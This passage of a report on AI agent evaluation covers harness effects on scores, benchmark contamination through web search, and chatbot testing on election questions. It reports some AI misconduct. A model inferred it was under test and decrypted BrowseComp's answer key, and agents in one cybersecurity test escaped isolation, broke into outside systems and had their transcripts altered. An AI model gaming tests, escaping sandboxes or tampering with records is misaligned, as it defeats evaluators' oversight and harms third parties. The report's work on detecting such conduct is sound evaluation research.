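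- **Full:** also has the model check itself at every step, watches for repeated actions and contradictions, validates the output, and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean for the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
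| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Mean for the harness | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The bottom row varies much more than the last column. We can measure how much more by splitting the variance of the nine scores into parts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so here it is measured in squared percentage points.

The three harness means are 4.94 points below, 0.11 points below and 5.06 points above the overall mean. The squares of these differences are 24.4, 0.01 and 25.6, which average 16.7.

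For the models, the distances are 0.06 above, 0.89 above and 0.94 below. The squares average 0.6.

The rest is *interaction*, the extent to which particular models suit particular harnesses. Without it, we could predict every score by adding the harness's difference from the overall mean to the model's mean. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, that gives 58.2 + 5.1, or about 63.2. It actually scored 65.5, which is 2.3 points more. Kimi K2.6 scored 1.7 points less than predicted in the same harness. Squaring all nine differences between actual and predicted scores and averaging them gives 1.8.

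The total is about 19.0 squared points, of which the harness accounts for 88%, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 7.8 between harness and model variance, which they calculated differently. They took the variance across harnesses for each model and averaged the three results, which gives 18.48. They then took the variance across models within each harness and averaged those, which gives 2.37. Both averages include the interaction, since 18.5 is 16.7 plus 1.8 and 2.4 is 0.6 plus 1.8. Without the interaction, the ratio would be about 30. Both ratios are legitimate descriptions of the grid, but the model component is so small that chance could change it a lot, so any ratio with it in the denominator will be unstable.

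The better harnesses got their results with fewer tokens. Over all three models, the minimal harness used 109 million tokens, the improved one 70 million and the full one 82 million. The full harness still cost about 10% more than the minimal one, $78 compared with $71. According to the run records, agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full harness caught many failed edits and useless test commands before submission. But each harness differs from the next in several ways, so the experiment measures the combined effect of those differences and can't show which one produced the gain.

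### How the design shaped the ratio

The researchers chose these three models because they had similar scores on a public coding leaderboard in April 2026 (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That suits the thesis, which is explicitly about comparable models, and a buyer who has narrowed the choice to a few near-equals. But it also makes the variance between models small before the experiment starts.

The finding that harnesses matter more than models depends on which models are compared. If the grid included an invented fourth model that scored ten points below the average of the other three in every harness, the harness variance would stay at 16.7, but the model variance would rise from 0.6 to 19.2. A ten-point gap between models isn't unusual on a leaderboard.

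The minimal harness also raises the ratio. Zhang and colleagues designed it as a baseline without retries or checks, and a developer choosing between finished products is unlikely to encounter one this basic. Excluding it lowers the harness variance from 16.7 to 6.7 and the ratio, calculated by their method, from 7.8 to 3.3. The harness still accounts for most of the variance between these three models, and the improved and full versions differ by about five points.

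The paper also counts ranking reversals, where two models swap places when the harness changes. With three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses, there were nine possible reversals, and six occurred. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 by 52.5 to 52.0 in the minimal harness, and Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by 59.0 to 58.5 in the improved one. Both pairs were tied in the first of the two runs.

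The other three reversals all involve GLM-5.1, which was last in the improved harness and first in the full one. This happened in both runs and is better evidence that some models gain more from checking than others. But GLM-5.1's lead over GPT-5.4 in the full harness was two points, or four successes in 200 attempts.

### One cell, run twice

Agents don't behave identically every time, so two harnesses can get different scores by chance. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in each of four harnesses on the same 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, with the randomness setting at zero. In one harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks, a score of 0.733. To measure the variation, they repeated that run with the same configuration, and the model solved the same 11 tasks plus two more, a score of 0.867.

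The largest harness effect in the same grid was GPT-4o's fall from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. Repeating a run without changing anything had moved a score by half that much. GPT-4o solved eight tasks in only one of the two harnesses, six of them in the better harness. Eight coin tosses give a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. The best sign of a real effect is that all three models did worst in the same harness, a ReAct-style loop, although they all attempted the same 15 tasks, so their results aren't independent.

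To estimate roughly how many tasks would be enough, suppose that two tasks in 15 change their result at random from run to run, in either direction. Two identical runs would then typically differ by about 9 points on 15 tasks, 3.7 points on 100 and 1.6 points on 500. That rate comes from a single repeated cell, which is weak evidence, and other set-ups vary less. In the experiment with nine scores, no repeat of the 100 tasks differed from the first run by more than one point, so random variation between runs can't explain the ten-point gap between the minimal and full harnesses.

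Repeated runs capture only part of the uncertainty, however. An agent might score the same twice on one set of 100 tasks and differently on another set, because some tasks happen to suit it. Confirming the small gaps between models in the grid would therefore require more tasks as well as more runs.

### Similar scores and different bills

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, July 2026) found much smaller effects on success. It ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, with one attempt per task.

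| Harness | Tasks solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tasks solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

With the same model, scores in different harnesses differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. The largest gap was between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 18 points. With Qwen, the interval for the same two harnesses ran from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 points in Goose's. With 50 tasks, the study couldn't rule out differences as large as the one between the minimal and full harnesses in the nine-score grid. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since Goose's 38% with MiniMax would be 19 tasks but the breakdown of results lists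 17.

Tokens used per solved task differ about 40-fold between Goose and OpenCode. Vats and Golev calculate this by dividing all the tokens a harness used, including those used on failed tasks, by the number of tasks it solved. This is a sensible measure of what a customer pays for each success, provided that every harness counts tokens the same way.

Goose's token count looks too low. With Qwen, it comes to about 13,500 tokens per task over an average of 18 turns, or about 750 per turn. That is roughly a page and a half of text, but an agent normally sends the model its instructions and the whole conversation so far at every turn. OpenCode's count of about 26,000 per turn is more plausible. Vats and Golev took Goose's figure from a single total that the harness reports, but for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK they added up input, output and reused text. They list differences in accounting as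 one possible cause of the gap but consider the 40-fold ratio robust. Comparing OpenCode with OpenHands-SDK is safer because both report tokens in the same way. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands-SDK with Qwen, and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

Token use can differ greatly between harnesses, though. Vats and Golev cite the original Terminal-Bench paper, in which two harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.7 points apart and one used 65 times as many input tokens as the other.

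Harnesses with the same score can also fail in different ways. OpenHands-SDK submitted wrong solutions as finished in six runs with Qwen and eight with MiniMax, whereas the other two harnesses never did. A user of OpenHands-SDK therefore has to check its work more carefully than a user of OpenCode, although both harnesses solved 50% of the tasks with one model and 46% with the other. On tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts (69%) and the other two harnesses in six of 16 each (38%). With so few attempts, the gap could shrink if more tasks were added.

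*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) compared the same three families of harness on 100 investment banking tasks. The tasks involve producing files such as financial models and slide decks, and took human bankers five hours each on average. An automated grader checks each set of files against a list of criteria, often more than 100, and the score is the weighted percentage of criteria met. The table gives averages over three runs.

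| Harness | Score, Claude Opus 4.6 | Score, GPT-5.2 | Minutes per task, Claude | Minutes per task, GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 54.5 | 11.7 | 29.5 |
| OpenCode | 53.2 | 56.1 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Goose | 52.9 | 56.7 | 14.8 | 17.1 |

For Claude, the choice of harness changed the score by 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs. For GPT-5.2, it changed the score by 2.2 points and the running time by a factor of 1.8, and the slowest harness had the lowest score.

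If we split the variance of these six scores as we did for the nine, the model accounts for 1.9 squared points, the harness for 0.2 and the interaction for 0.2. Here the model matters more, even though the two models are less than three points apart on average. Zhang and colleagues wrote that such a result, on long tasks with comparable models, would count against their thesis. It shows that the large harness effect doesn't hold for all long tasks, though the grid is small and a score that gives partial credit may respond less to the harness than the all-or-nothing result of a bug fix.

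These two studies may have found so little difference between harnesses because both compared mature, general-purpose ones, whose designers have probably all dealt with basic problems such as failed tools and overflowing contexts. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, and Lau and colleagues used a common prompt for each task. This makes the comparison of the software cleaner, but it removes one way real products differ.

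### A prediction about stronger models that failed

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) registered, before any data was collected, the prediction that harnesses matter less as models improve. A strong model might recover from a bad tool or keep track of a messy context without help. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2.

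Five models attempted every question three times in each of three harnesses. The baseline was a ReAct loop. The second harness used separate calls to the model to plan the work, carry it out and review it. In the third, the model wrote a plan and then followed it.

The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness, leaving out runs that crashed because of a fault at the provider.

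| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | 25 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Level 2 | 26 | 22 | 28 | 17 | 6 |

The prediction holds on the easier Level 1 questions, where the gap shrinks steadily from the smallest Claude model to the largest, but fails on the harder Level 2 questions, where Opus has the largest gap. Opus got 56% of the Level 2 questions right in the baseline and 84% in the harness with a reviewer. On Level 1 it already got 83% right in the baseline, so a better harness could add little. Perhaps a strong model benefits from a good harness mainly on questions that are still hard for it, but that doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 hardly changed at either level.

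The 28-point swing comes with two large qualifications. The first is that it leaves out runs that crashed because Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own published software couldn't read. Most of these crashes happened in the two planning harnesses, and counting them as wrong answers reduces Opus's Level 2 gap to 14 points. Leaving them out is fair only if the lost runs would have gone as well as the others, but the error arose when the model fetched web pages, so those runs may have involved harder questions than average.

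The two planning harnesses also had different tools from the baseline. They had a web search tool and a text editor, while the baseline had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with the baseline mix the effects of planning and tools. Either could explain the results for Opus. In Starace's statistical model, the two planning harnesses, which shared the same tools, improved on the baseline by almost the same amount. Better web search could have produced much of that improvement.

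The GAIA study also has a clear case of interaction. Gemini in the plan-first harness had the highest score of any combination on Level 2, at 86.0%, and the lowest cost, at $0.23 per correct answer. Haiku in the same harness got only 22.6% of the easier Level 1 questions right, far below its results in the other two. An evaluator who chose this harness for every model because it worked best for Gemini would have greatly underrated Haiku. (All of these runs had the models' optional reasoning mode switched off, so the results may not carry over to products that use it.)

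### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most leaderboards show each model in a single harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a research group at Princeton University, includes a general-purpose harness and at least one specialised for the task type for each of its nine benchmarks. The table describes the data that Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* in October 2026. A model at two reasoning settings counts as two models.

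| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Models | Harnesses | Combinations tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssistantBench | Slow, tedious web research | 33 | 18 | 2 | 30 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | 34 | 3 | 56 |
| GAIA | General assistant questions | 165 | 21 | 2 | 34 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 300 | 13 | 2 | 23 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | 17 | 3 | 37 |
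| ScienceAgentBench | Analysing scientific data | 102 | 19 | 2 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software bugs | 50 | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| τ-bench Airline | Airline customer service | 50 | 23 | 3 | 42 |
| USACO | Competition programming | 307 | 13 | 2 | 14 |

The data cover 54 models, 13 harnesses and 29,923 attempts at a task. The tests cost more than $47,000, which helps explain why so many combinations of model and harness are missing. USACO has 14 combinations for 13 models, so only one model ran in both harnesses. The leaderboard also excludes one of τ-bench's own harnesses because the worked examples it gave the model overlapped with the test questions.

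Some of the gaps between harnesses on HAL are large. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised harness, SWE-agent, and 34% in the general one. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the general harness. The gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

Sonnet and GPT-5 both scored 34 points lower in the general harness than in SWE-agent, so Sonnet led by 22 points in both. But comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. Someone who had only Sonnet's 34% from the general harness and GPT-5's 46% from SWE-agent would conclude that GPT-5 was better at fixing bugs.

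Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely harnesses agree on the order of models. They measured how much of the variation between models is common to two harnesses that test the same models on the same tasks. A value of 1 means the two harnesses would rank the models identically, and 0 means the ranking in one would not help predict the ranking in the other. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% intervals run from almost 0 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard.

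A benchmark can rank model-harness combinations reliably even when the models rank differently in different harnesses. On the same kind of scale, Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of HAL's rankings at 0.94 to 0.99 for particular combinations, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. A model's unusual success in one harness is part of what a ranking of combinations measures, but it counts as error when ranking the models themselves.

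Adding tasks does little to reduce that error. Let *M* be the variance of the differences between models that last from one harness to another, *I* the variance of the interaction, and *h* the number of harnesses tested. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can't exceed

*M* / (*M* + *I*/*h*)

If *M* and *I* are equal, the limit is 0.50 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.80 with four. Hardy and colleagues calculated that increasing the number of tasks on Online-Mind2Web from 300 to infinity would raise the reliability from 0.148 to 0.153. Having infinitely many tasks would not add more than 0.10 on any benchmark.

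They also could not tell whether models or harnesses differ more in overall strength across all nine benchmarks. This comparison is broader than the one that produced the ratio of 7.8, because HAL includes strong and weak models rather than three of nearly equal strength. On individual tasks, though, there is an 84% probability that the harness matters more than the model. Two harnesses can therefore reach similar totals by solving different tasks, as OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode did on the command line. HAL's specialised harnesses may exaggerate this, because people often develop them together with the benchmark they run on.

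## Web-search agents that find the test's answers online

An evaluator can give every coding agent the same files, but an agent that searches the web works with whatever is online that day, which may include the test itself. Once researchers publish a benchmark, papers quote its questions and people upload copies of the data. An agent can then get a question right by finding the answer key, but users need it to answer questions that have no answer key.

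In 2025, OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions, to measure how well agents find hard-to-find facts online. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers aimed for questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily checked answers. The developers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent couldn't solve them. A typical question describes something through several obscure clues without naming it. The answers are online in encrypted form.

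### Eleven answers from benchmark material

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two configurations in which the company tested the model on BrowseComp. In one, a single agent did all the searching and could use up to 10 million tokens. In the other, a coordinating agent had no tools of its own and could only start other agents, each of which searched the web with its own context. The single agent scored 83.97% and the group scored 86.81%.

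In March 2026, a month after publishing these scores, Anthropic lowered both after an improved detection system flagged 11 problems that the group of agents had solved with benchmark material. In nine of them, the agents had come across leaked answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes the other two. After long and fruitless searches, the model inferred from the oddly specific wording of the question that it might be taking a test, worked out which test it was, and obtained the answer key. It confirmed the answer with an ordinary web search in one case and submitted it unchecked in the other.

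The model tried the same thing on 16 other problems and failed for technical reasons. In four cases, it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply. Logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also show agents searching for a benchmark instead of doing the task. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a security problem, because it hadn't restricted the model's searches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI centre tests models for the government, uses a broader definition of cheating, which doesn't require a model to have broken a stated rule or even to have understood that the solution was unwelcome.

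The 11 flagged problems are 0.87% of the test. Anthropic reports three, or 0.24%, for the single agent. A group of agents can open more pages in parallel, so it has more chances to find a leaked answer. If that explains the difference, the contamination rate depends on the harness as well as the model, and a developer who checks one configuration can't assume the result holds for another.

The evidence for a difference is weak, though. If both configurations were equally prone to the problem and the cases were independent, 14 cases would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. The two counts also may not be comparable, because Anthropic describes the single agent's three cases as additional to those its original detection system had caught, whereas the 11 may be a full count.

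### Three lost answers

Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems. The agents solved eight of them again. The number of right answers fell by three, from 1,099 to 1,096, which lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The single agent's score fell by the same amount, from 83.97% to 83.73%, but under a stricter rule. Anthropic marked its three answers wrong without giving it another try. Under that rule, the group would have lost all 11 answers and scored 85.94%, and its lead over the single agent would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8. Rerunning estimates what a system would score without the leaks, while marking the answers wrong gives credit only for answers it reached in the intended way. Both rules are defensible, but a comparison should apply the same one to both systems.

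On a test of 1,266 questions, a score near 87% has a standard error of about one point, so a correction of 0.24 points hardly matters for ranking systems. It matters more for interpreting the score. Anthropic's first detection system missed cases that the second one caught, and the second may have missed some too. The 16 failed attempts are also a concern, because technical problems stopped them. With better tools for opening files, the same model might have succeeded, and its score could have risen by up to 1.3 points without any improvement in its research.

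Contamination can also lower a score. The four runs that ended without a usable answer failed at least partly because the agent searched for a test. A customer's question might not have prompted that search, so in those cases the BrowseComp score may understate the product's ability.

### From a suspicious link to a copied answer

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *search-time contamination* for cases where a system finds a test's questions or answers online while taking the test. The researchers ran three search agents from Perplexity on HLE and two other tests, and checked whether the agents retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. On HLE, each agent did so for about 3.4% of the questions. Blocking the site cut accuracy on the affected questions by about 15 percentage points, or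 roughly half a point on the test as a whole.

The detector was crude. For HLE, it flagged any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", so it would have flagged a dataset with "athletes" in its address. It didn't check other websites or whether a flagged page gave the answer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels and detect each one differently:

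- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include a link that seems to lead to a benchmark. The detector compares web addresses with a list of patterns, which covers dataset names and sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the study site Quizlet.
- **Question context:** the agent retrieves the wording of the question or the passage it came from, but not the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides it by the length of the question.
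- **Explicit answer:** the retrieved text contains both the question and its answer. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decides whether this has happened.

On one test, the third detector found 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, people confirmed 94.85% of the cases it had flagged. Wang and colleagues then used the detectors on six sets of medical and biological questions, mainly with the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch. The table shows how many questions reached the first and third levels, and the agent's scores with and without web search.

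| Test | Questions | Benchmark link in the results | Explicit answer retrieved | Score without search | Score with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 401 (32%) | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 162 (30%) | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 1,556 (74%) | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 994 (41%) | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |
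| HLE subset | 149 | 72 (48%) | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 95 (32%) | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |

Benchmark links were common, but on their own they showed little about whether the agent had benefited. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with such links than on those without. Finding an explicit answer made a clear difference. On MedMCQA, only 19% of the agent's provisional answers were right just before it found one, compared with 79% a turn later. (The first figure is a little unfair, because a turn with no provisional answer counts as wrong.)

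Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates performance by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from the HLE subset, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions without a benchmark link. Because these are different sets of questions, the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. The agent retrieved explicit answers to three of the 149 questions, so copying can have added at most two points to its score.

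MedMCQA is better evidence of inflation because the agent found the answers to almost a quarter of the benchmark's questions. It got 95% of those right, compared with 84% of the questions where it saw only a benchmark link. If it would have got 84% of them right without seeing the answers, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its total score. If it would have got only 72.5% right, its score without search, they added about 5.4 points. Under either assumption, copied answers account for less than half of the 15-point gain from search.

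An agent can also find many answers without gaining much from them. For 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so all its searching can have added only about two points.

Whether finding an answer online counts as contamination depends on what the test is meant to measure. Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on those MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, a test whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leak rate was 78%. A doctor who puts a research question to such a product would want it to find the relevant article. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count access to an answer as contamination only if it lets a system reach the score without using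 the ability that the score is claimed to measure. By that definition, finding the article is contamination in a test of medical reasoning but not in a test of literature search.

### Searching for an answer or confirming one

Even without leaks, a high BrowseComp score may not show that an agent is good at searching, because the model may already know the answers from training and use the web only to confirm them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigates how often this happens.

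Two of its experiments use *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which matches 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. People checked which documents supported each answer. In the first experiment, six models answered the questions without tools. In the second, they could search the collection with all the supporting documents removed. For both experiments, the table gives the percentage of questions that a model got right in at least one of four attempts. The last two columns give average scores with normal web search, on BrowseComp and on a new set of questions about recent events.

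| Model | No tools | Search with the evidence removed | BrowseComp, web search | LiveBrowseComp, web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 |

The first column shows that the models could answer many of these questions from memory, even though the answers were supposed to be hard to find, but four attempts leave some room for lucky guesses. The second column is harder to interpret. The researchers think agents search to confirm their own guesses and get lost when they find no confirmation. But an agent searching only for confirmation could have kept its first guess, and these agents mostly abandoned right answers. The remaining documents included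 many chosen because they resemble the evidence without supporting the answer, so the agents may have trusted the search results too much. An agent that declines to answer without evidence would also lose points here, though many users would prefer that behaviour.

The search records support the researchers' interpretation more directly. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The first finding isn't necessarily a fault, since human researchers also base searches on their own hunches, but failing to use evidence soon after finding it is harder to excuse.

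Each of the new test's 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With web search, the 11 models tested scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People who hadn't helped write the questions solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's, which suggests the new questions aren't simply harder.

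The models' inability to answer from memory probably explains part of the fall, but it doesn't explain the differences between models well. MiniMax M2.5 could answer about twice as many questions from memory as the other models in the table, so its score should have fallen the most. It fell 32 points, while the others fell between 23 and 34. Search engines may also cover obscure recent pages less well, which could hinder agents more than people.

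The order of the models changed somewhat. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last of the 11 on BrowseComp to sixth, while GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. The same three models stayed on top, but the first and second swapped places. The new ranking would have been much more useful to a buyer considering DeepSeek v3.2 than to someone choosing among the leaders.

Relying on memory is fine for that buyer, because a product that recalls the right answer and confirms it with one search is quick and cheap. It becomes a problem when the buyer asks about last week's events or the company's own files, which the model can't recall.

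### What each remedy does to realism

Blocking the sites that host a benchmark is the fix that least changes what an agent can find online, but it only works for copies the evaluator knows about. Han and colleagues found that other users had uploaded copies of access-restricted tests to Hugging Face, some without the marker text that helps developers keep test data out of training. Blocking also removes legitimate material, since GitHub and Hugging Face hold a lot of documentation that a real user's agent could read. When Han and colleagues instead excluded pages published after each test's release, scores on HLE fell further, but this filter also removes useful new pages.

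How much internet access to allow depends on the task. NIST's AI centre says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it is moving its coding tests fully offline. It will still allow software installation and a list of approved sites in its cybersecurity tests, where it had found agents using the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. The centre had also discovered that it was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either setup, so the centre learned of the difference only by reading the other evaluators' transcripts.

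Fresh questions address both memorized and leaked answers without restricting the agent's web access. But they don't stay fresh, because LiveBrowseComp's questions are now on Hugging Face and later models will train on text about the events they cover. Each new set needs writers and several independent checkers, and its scores aren't strictly comparable with those from the previous set. A test limited to obscure recent facts also leaves out the older and better-known subjects that people often ask about.

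An offline copy of the web gives every system the same pages, so another team can repeat the test a year later. It also lets an evaluator change only the search method and measure the effect. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 55.9% on BrowseComp-Plus with an older search method that matches words, and 70.1% with a newer one that matches meaning. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% and 35.4% with the same two methods, but 93.5% when the researchers gave it the supporting documents. GPT-4.1 therefore struggled mainly with finding the evidence rather than using it, which would have been hard to determine from a live test.

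A frozen collection is much smaller and tidier than the live web. Chen and colleagues could find and verify complete evidence for only 830 of the 1,266 questions, so the collection leaves out some questions whose evidence was hard to recover. To see whether size mattered, they added millions of other pages, which made the collection nearly 100 times larger. The score of one open model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the newer search method but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with the older one. The newer method still did better, but its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. *CORE* (2026) runs the same questions on about 553 million documents from a collection that others had built for another purpose. Even that collection can't reproduce pages that change, links that fail or a commercial search engine's ranking. Models can also still answer some questions from memory, as the no-tools scores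 show.

Of these remedies, only reading the traces leaves the agent's environment unchanged. It finds contamination but doesn't prevent it, and long runs produce too much text for people to read in full. Anthropic combined trace review with blocking when it tested Opus 4.6 on HLE with web access. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed every transcript, people checked the ones it flagged, and Anthropic marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. An improved version of the review process later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. NIST recommends using several models as reviewers and giving them the intended solution, so that they can recognise an unintended one. Outsiders usually can't review a commercial product's traces, because the company withholds them.

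Traces are also only as reliable as the system that stores them. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity test, with some safety settings deliberately relaxed, escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. For tests of that kind, evaluators need a separate record of network traffic, stored where the agent can't reach it.

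A benchmark can be clean in one run and contaminated in the next, so its creators can't guarantee the scores that other people publish. Angulo and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports a score to state what network access the system had and whether anyone reviewed the transcripts. They examined 21 documents about systems that could have obtained answers during a test, and only one fully explained how the testers had dealt with that possibility. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed about whether the question applied, so the count is approximate.

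## Chatbots tested through the developer interface and as public products

Voters who ask a chatbot about a registration deadline use an app or a website, while researchers who need thousands of answers often use the API because a script can send the questions automatically. Both routes may lead to the same underlying model, but they don't necessarily share a system prompt, search settings or on-screen notices. In autumn 2026 this difference caused a public dispute, after a test in which about a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date.

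### Seven products and the questions voters type

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, and the firm Dewey Digital carried it out. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters type. The questions covered voting rules, candidates and likely winners in 63 close races in the US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the researchers had analysed 151,872 answers by late October, with about ten citations each.

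In a sample of October's answers, 13.9% of those on voting logistics contained at least one wrong or outdated statement. 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If every product supplied an equal share of the sample, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall rate of 13.9% therefore understates the problem for Claude and Copilot and overstates it for most of the others.

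Gardner's summary doesn't give the number of graded answers per product, which affects how certain the ranking is. With 100 answers each, the 95% intervals would run from about 25% to 43% for Claude and from 6% to 17% for ChatGPT. With 30 each, the intervals would overlap, running from about 19% to 51% for Claude and from 3% to 26% for ChatGPT.

Refusals also affect the comparison. When the researchers asked the same voting questions in English and Spanish, 14% of the English attempts and 32% of the Spanish ones ended in a refusal, an error or no answer. A product can't give a wrong answer to a question it refuses, so a low error rate may partly reflect frequent refusals.

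### Which safeguards could have been missing

In November 2026, NPR reported a dispute over a test that included Claude, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The testers replied that they had got comparable results on the web interface.

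Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes several measures that the objection could refer to, and they would have affected the test in different ways.

Anthropic includes instructions on political neutrality in the system prompt for every Claude.ai conversation. These instructions could change how Claude compares two candidates, but they would probably do little to correct a mistake about a voter registration deadline.

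Claude.ai also shows a banner when someone asks about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. For the midterms, it pointed to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with current information. The banner doesn't alter Claude's answer, so a wrong date still counts towards the 13.9%, but a voter who follows the link may find the right one. A test without the banner could therefore overstate the harm to voters, even though the error rate would be the same.

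Web search is the feature most likely to affect accuracy, because a model's training data doesn't include later rule changes. When Anthropic tested more than 600 prompts about the midterms with search enabled, Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. If Claude had searched that often in the October test, it would have answered at most 8% of the questions from memory alone, too few to account for an error rate of one in three. So either Claude searched much less often in that test, or it searched and still gave wrong answers. Anthropic's evaluation didn't check whether the answers that followed a search were right.

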